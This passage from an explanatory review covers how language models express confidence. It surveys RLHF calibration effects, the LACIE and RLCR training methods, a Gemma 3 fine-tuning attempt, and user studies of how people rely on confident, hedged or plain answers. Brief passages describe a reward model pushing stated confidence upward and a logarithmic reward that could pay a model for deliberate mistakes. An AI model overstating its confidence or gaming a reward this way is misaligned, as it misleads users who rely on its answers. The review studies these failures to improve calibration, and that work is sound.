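| PPO-C | 0.33 | 0.54 | 53.6% |

The paper says that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but this model's average ECE fell slightly, probably because its accuracy rose. The third row is better evidence that the reward model harms calibration. For that row, some training prompts asked for a confidence score, so the reward model's preference for high scores could influence training directly. The ECE rose to 0.46, and the scores became almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

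Both corrections reduced the ECE. Accuracy stayed within about half a point of ordinary RLHF, and scores on two tests of general chat ability changed only slightly. But the AUROC stayed close to 0.55, so for this model the corrections mostly lowered the stated confidence without making it better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The results were more encouraging for Mistral-7B with step-by-step reasoning, where PPO-M raised the AUROC from 0.52 to 0.60 on maths problems and from 0.58 to 0.66 on science questions.

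### Training with a listener or a calibration reward

In *LACIE*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) trained models on their wording as well as their explicit statements of confidence. One model answers a question, and a second model, acting as a listener, decides whether to accept the answer. The training uses both the listener's decision and the answer key, so a good reply has to convince the listener when it's right and sound doubtful when it's wrong.

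The researchers trained Mistral-7B and two Llama3 models on trivia questions. After training, the models' confidence better distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and the models were much more truthful on TruthfulQA, which wasn't part of the training. They also abstained more often, which is a disadvantage on any test that gives no credit for "I don't know", even if the extra refusals replace wrong answers. The method addresses the problem of missing weakeners more directly than one that trains only numerical confidence, but its success depends on whether the simulated listener reacts as people do.

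Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, changed the right-or-wrong reward instead. In their method, RLCR, the model reasons, answers and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. The reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared error of the confidence, as in the Brier score. If the answer has a chance $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

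Because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule, the expected reward under RLCR is highest when the model's stated confidence $q$ equals the probability $p$ that its answer is correct, where it equals $p^2$. RLCR therefore rewards a model for saying when it is guessing, whereas the ordinary reward would be the same whatever confidence the model stated. But RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain, because $p^2$ rises with $p$ and the model still does best by giving its most likely answer.

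Not every proper scoring rule would work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a logarithmic penalty, which has no upper limit, could reward deliberate mistakes. With a natural logarithm, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. A deliberately wrong answer stated with zero confidence would earn 0. Squared error avoids this problem because the 50% answer would earn 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, which is more than the deliberate mistake earns.

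Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration and kept accuracy strong, including on kinds of questions the model wasn't trained on. It also did better than separate classifiers trained to predict whether an answer was right. *ConfTuner* (2025) and *RL-ARC* (2026) build on the same idea. *ConfTuner* uses a version of the Brier score for fine-tuning, and *RL-ARC* also takes account of the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning. These methods train a model to give a number on request, so they don't show whether it would also start writing "I'm not sure" in ordinary conversation.

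### A failed attempt on Gemma 3 4B

Training for calibrated confidence can also fail, as Cacioli (2026) found with a small Google model, Gemma 3 4B, in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, though only 57.2% were right. A simple classifier using the model's internal activity separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the stated confidence did, with an AUROC of up to 0.84 compared with 0.55.

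Cacioli had the model answer 2,000 training questions ten times each and turned the number of right answers into a target, from 5% for none to 95% for ten. He then fine-tuned the model to write an answer followed by the target. The preregistered plan kept only the 1,107 questions for which the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This filter removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, and the training failed. Cacioli then tried again with all 2,000 questions, which wasn't part of the plan:

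| 1,000 new trivia questions | Before training | Preregistered training | Later attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with near-maximum confidence | 97.7% | 98.4% | 49.8% |
| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.77 |
| Accuracy | 57.2% | 49.6% | 49.7% |

The model had hardly any examples to learn from, so the failure doesn't show that it couldn't learn to express doubt. In the later attempt it did learn, but only crudely. Nearly all its answers had a confidence of either 5% or 95%. Of those at 95%, 77% were right, and of those at 5%, 22% were right. When Cacioli shuffled the targets among the questions, the AUROC was 0.50, so the improvement came from the targets, not from fine-tuning in general.

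The paper describes the targets as self-consistency, but the method counts right answers, so it needs questions with known solutions. The positive result comes from a single training run on one model.

After Cacioli's training, accuracy on a sample of MMLU questions that weren't part of the training rose from 54% to 77%, which seems too high. Even the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model got only 74% on MMLU in tests by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, though they used a different sample of questions. Cacioli's training also changed the format of the answers, and he had to use a different program to read them, so the rise may not reflect better knowledge.

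Both attempts lowered accuracy on trivia by more than seven points. Before training, a user who accepted every answer the model gave with near-maximum confidence would have got about 560 right answers and 420 wrong ones per 1,000 questions. After the later attempt, the same user would have got about 384 right answers and 114 wrong ones. The error rate among confident answers fell from about 43% to 23%, but the user also lost almost a third of the right answers.

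## How people read confident, doubtful and unmarked answers

A wrong answer does harm only when someone relies on it. In a 2023 user study, people relied on answers with no confidence wording almost as often as on answers with "I'm certain", and far less often on answers that expressed doubt. Training models to leave out "I'm not sure" therefore removes the words most likely to make a reader check.

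### Reliance on single phrases

Zhou and colleagues tested how people respond to common phrases from their 2023 experiment. Participants had to name capitals that few people know, such as Palau's, with help from an imaginary AI assistant called Marvin. In the control group, 25 people each saw 106 questions. They saw only the beginning of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the name of a city. From that wording, they had to decide whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer later.

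| Wording | Replies people relied on |
|---|---|
| Strengthener | 89% |
| Plain statement | 86% |
| Weakener | 9.5% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that people interpret plain statements as confident. But the study measured what people chose to do, not how certain Marvin sounded to them. Someone may rely on a plain statement because nothing in it suggests caution. The result may also depend on the other replies in the test. A plain reply may sound more certain next to "I'm not sure, maybe it's" than in an ordinary chat, and less certain next to "I'm 100% certain it's".

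The averages hide large differences between phrases:

| Phrase | Relied on |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "I'm somewhat confident it's" | 36% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "It's very likely it's" | 56% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "I'm fairly confident it's" | 72% |
| "I'm confident it's" | 92% |
| "I'm 100% certain it's" | 96% |

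People mostly agreed about the most confident and most doubtful phrases but disagreed about those in between. About half would act on "I'm pretty sure", and the other half would check.

Small differences in the table mean little, because each person accounts for 4 percentage points. Two more people relied on "I am confident it's" (100%) than on "I'm confident it's". The full list contains "I am not confident, maybe it's" twice, once with 0% and once with 8%, while the contracted form, "I'm not confident, maybe it's", got 20%. Chance may also explain why more people relied on "likely" than on "very likely".

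The figure for weakeners is low partly because the researchers added "maybe it's" to most of the phrases when they turned them into beginnings of replies, so "I'm not sure, maybe it's" expresses doubt twice. A model that writes "I'm not completely certain, but it's Dodoma" would probably persuade more people.

### The probabilities people attach to phrases

These percentages are the share of people who relied on an answer, not how likely they thought it was to be right. If all 25 people thought a "likely" answer had a 60% chance of being right, and were willing to rely on anything above 50%, all of them would rely on it and the figure would be 100%.

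In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) showed 94 people in the US sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today" and asked how probable the speaker thought the event was, from 0 to 100 in steps of 5. The sentences used 14 phrases, ranging from "highly unlikely" to "almost certain". The statements concerned things participants couldn't know, such as whether someone's boss owns a blue car, so their own knowledge shouldn't have influenced their answers.

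As a group, people gave higher numbers to phrases that express more certainty, but they often disagreed about what number a phrase meant. On average, the most common number for a phrase made up only 28% of responses, and a typical person's average for a phrase was about 9 points away from the group's. A model that uses "likely" to mean exactly the group's average would therefore still mislead some readers slightly.

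The researchers gave the same task to ten language models, including GPT-4 and Gemini. Seven of them agreed with the group better than the average participant did. But when the statements were about well-known facts, the models' own beliefs affected how they interpreted the phrases. On average, the six best models gave the same phrases numbers 7 points lower when the statement was false. For "possible", the difference was 49.5 points. People showed a much smaller effect.

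The same thing can happen when a model rewrites someone else's text. In one example, ChatGPT wrote headlines for two passages in which scientists called a claim "probable". For a claim about human causes of climate change, it wrote that scientists "conclude". For a claim that vaccination raises the risk of autism, it wrote that the study "suggests" a "possible link". The second headline is arguably more responsible, but neither accurately reports how sure the scientists were.

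Some researchers use a model instead of human readers to score how confident an answer sounds. If the model detects that an answer is wrong, it may rate the wording as less confident than a person would. The scores would then overstate how well the wording alerts readers to errors.

A model may also order phrases by strength differently from its readers. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) lists mean probabilities for GPT-4o's phrases on science questions, including 0.71 for "I think" and 0.645 for "I'm confident". In the Marvin study, people relied on "I'm confident" about twice as often as on "I think". The reversal is only weak evidence because all the listed values for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31, which suggests that many of them come from a single answer.

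### Fifty rounds with Marvin

People who use a chatbot regularly can learn how far to trust its phrases. To study this, Zhou and colleagues had new groups of 25 people play 50 rounds of a game with Marvin. In each round, players saw a question and Marvin's full answer, decided whether to rely on it, and then saw how their decision affected their score:

| Decision | Marvin is right | Marvin is wrong |
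|---|---|---|
| Rely on Marvin | +1 | −1 |
| Look up the answer | 0 | 0 |

Half of Marvin's answers were wrong, so always relying on them gave a total score of zero, as did always looking up the answer. To score higher, players had to use the wording of the answers or their own knowledge.

In the calibrated version, strengtheners came with right answers and weakeners with wrong ones. Players understood this almost from the start. In the first 20 rounds they relied on 94% of answers with strengtheners and 7% of those with weakeners, and after that on 99% and about 1%. Over the whole game, 97% of their decisions were correct, meaning they relied on a right answer or looked up a wrong one.

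In the overconfident version, Marvin stated five wrong answers with certainty during the first 20 rounds, such as "I'm sure the capital of Vanuatu is Luganville" (it is Port Vila). Players relied on these answers 73% of the time. The remaining 30 rounds were calibrated. In an underconfident version, Marvin expressed doubt about five right answers in the first 20 rounds.

| Version | Correct decisions in the first 20 rounds | Correct decisions in the last 30 rounds |
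|---|---|---|
| Overconfident | 76% | 86% |
| Underconfident | 66% | 98% |

The players' early score of 76% was close to what they would have got by relying on every answer with a strengthener and looking up every answer with a weakener, which would have given 15 correct decisions out of 20, or 75%. About two-thirds of the answers with strengtheners were right in those rounds, so relying on all of them was still the best policy for someone who didn't know the capitals. The paper describes the players as overreliant on Marvin's confident errors, but the early score doesn't show poor judgment. The errors misled people because Marvin's wording didn't distinguish them from his right answers.

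The 86% in the later rounds is more worrying, because the same policy would then have given a perfect score. Five confident errors had made people worse at using phrases that had become completely reliable. After five underconfident answers, people recovered almost fully. One possible reason, which the study didn't test, is that people lost a point when they relied on a confident error but only missed gaining one when they looked up a right answer.

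Confident errors may also have made people take doubt less seriously. Players in the overconfident version relied on 9% of answers with weakeners, although all of those answers were wrong. The paper compares this with 3% in the control group, but elsewhere it gives 9.5% for that group. The 3% better fits the calibrated game, where reliance rates of 7% in the early rounds and 1% later would average about 3%. If the figure comes from that game, the effect may be real, but it is small.

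All these results come from small groups of English speakers in the US whose pay didn't depend on their scores. The researchers removed the lowest-scoring 20% of players to exclude people who weren't trying, which probably left 20 in each group. This may also have removed some people who tried but misread the phrases, so the 97% is probably too high for users in general.

### Doubt in answers to medical questions

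A larger, preregistered experiment found a much weaker response to doubt. In *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024), 404 people answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers that the researchers had adapted from Microsoft's Copilot and attributed to a fictional AI search engine. Participants could follow the links in the answers or search the internet themselves.

The AI answers were right for four questions and wrong for the other four. In two of the groups, half of the answers began with an expression of doubt. It was in the first person for one group, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", and impersonal for the other, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers assigned the doubt at random, so it didn't indicate which answers were wrong.

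| | No doubt | First-person doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 104 | 92 | 94 | 114 |
| Final answer agreed with the AI | 81% | 75% | 78% | 58% |
| Final answer was right | 64% | 73% | 68% | 74% |

First-person doubt significantly reduced agreement and increased accuracy compared with no doubt. Impersonal doubt had smaller effects that could be due to chance. The two groups didn't differ significantly from each other in agreement or accuracy, so these results don't establish that first-person wording works better. When answers were compared within each group, impersonal doubt had the larger effect, lowering agreement from 85% to 71%, while first-person doubt lowered it from 80% to 73%.

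People agreed with more than 70% of doubtful answers, whereas people in the Marvin study relied on fewer than 10% of weakeners. Much of the difference comes from what the studies counted. Someone who looked up the AI's answer, found that it was right and then gave it counted as agreeing with the AI, but would have counted as not relying on Marvin. People also often agreed by coincidence, because they could only answer "yes" or "no". Even those who never saw the AI's answers gave the same answer as the AI 58% of the time.

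Participants' reports of which sources they used are closer to the Marvin measure. The first-person group reported using 73% of the AI's answers that expressed no doubt and 57% of those that did. This drop is still much smaller than in the Marvin study, perhaps because the medical answers came with explanations and links.

An exploratory analysis shows when the doubt helped. These are the shares of final answers that were right:

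| | AI right, no doubt | AI right, doubt | AI wrong, no doubt | AI wrong, doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person group | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| Impersonal group | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

Doubt prevented some errors, but when the AI gave a wrong answer with doubt, participants still got only about half of the questions right. Without any AI answers, people got 65% of the same questions right.

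Doubt also made people reject some right answers. Impersonal doubt raised people's accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 12 when the AI was right. If these effects stayed the same, adding doubt at random would improve accuracy overall only if the AI was wrong at least 43% of the time, or about 26% for first-person doubt. With a more accurate system, doubt would lower people's accuracy overall unless it appeared mainly on wrong answers.

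First-person doubt also made people less willing to use the system. They rated their willingness at 2.9 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.3 when the system expressed no doubt and 3.4 when it expressed impersonal doubt. A company that wants people to keep using its chatbot therefore has a reason to avoid first-person doubt, even though such doubt reduced errors in this study.

### Explanations that sound better than the answers are

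Chatbots often give reasons for their answers, which could help readers judge whether the answers are right. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 301 people in two main experiments. Participants read a question and a model's explanation, such as "The answer is [A] Velocity. This is because...", and estimated the chance that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which participants didn't see.

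The researchers also had the models write versions of the explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". To see the effect of matching the wording to the model's probabilities, they kept only the ratings of explanations that matched. For example, if GPT-3.5's probability was 0.65 or lower, they kept only the ratings of the "not sure" version.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
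|---|---|---|---|
| ECE of the model's probabilities | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| ECE of people's estimates, ordinary explanations | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| ECE of people's estimates, matched wording | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| AUROC of the model's probabilities | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUROC of people's estimates, ordinary explanations | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| AUROC of people's estimates, matched wording | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

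People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy and were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better, so they contained information that the explanations left out.

The researchers chose questions that covered all levels of model confidence about equally, which made the test harder than a random selection. GPT-4o mini got 63% of these questions right, compared with 85% of a larger sample. People would probably be less overconfident on the larger sample, because the answers they believed would more often be right.

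Matching the wording to the model's probabilities clearly helped, but the benefit is probably smaller than the table shows. The researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. For GPT-3.5, ECE averaged 0.20 and AUROC averaged 0.65 over all the cut-offs they tried, which is still better than with ordinary explanations. Nobody in the experiment used an assistant whose wording matched its confidence throughout.

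Longer explanations also made people more confident, without making them better at spotting errors. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, while the shortest replies had about nine words and gave no reasons. A long explanation may therefore partly cancel the effect of "I am not sure". Readers also have to guess which part of the explanation is doubtful. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes a user study that compares marking doubtful words, parts of the reasoning or the whole response.

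On the multiple-choice questions, recognising a doubtful answer didn't help people find the right one. Participants also gave their own answers, and matched wording didn't make these more accurate. When they rejected the model's choice, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's choice was right 39% of the time. First-person doubt did improve accuracy in the medical experiment, where people could search for the answer, which suggests that a warning is most useful to people who can check.

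### Counting plain statements as confident

If people rely on plain statements almost as often as on strengtheners, a count of the errors likely to mislead them should include both, which the 47% from 2023 does not. Leaving aside the basic prompt, about 43% of the answers in the 2023 experiment had no marker. If these were right as often as the models' answers overall, about 45% of the time, 1,000 typical answers would look like this:

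| Answers counted as confident | Number | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a strengthener | 200 | 94 | 47% |
| With a strengthener or no marker | 630 | about 330 | about 52% |

The error rate rises only a little, but the number of wrong answers that seem confident more than triples. They would make up about 60% of all wrong answers instead of 17%.

The difference is greatest in ordinary use. With the basic prompt, nearly all the answers were plain statements, which people in the Marvin study relied on 86% of the time. A count of confident errors based on strengtheners would still be close to zero.

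Rathi and colleagues found that 11% of GPT-4o's confident answers in English were wrong, but this rate also leaves out most of the model's answers, because they had no marker.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a test in which ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time but hedged only 7.5% of its responses. Even if every hedged response was wrong, 64% of the unhedged responses were also wrong, and their wording would not have warned a reader.

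The 86% may not apply to every plain statement, because the participants knew almost nothing about the capitals and the study dates from 2023. People who know the subject, or who have since seen chatbots make mistakes, may check more often. Even then, they couldn't tell from the wording which plain statements to check.
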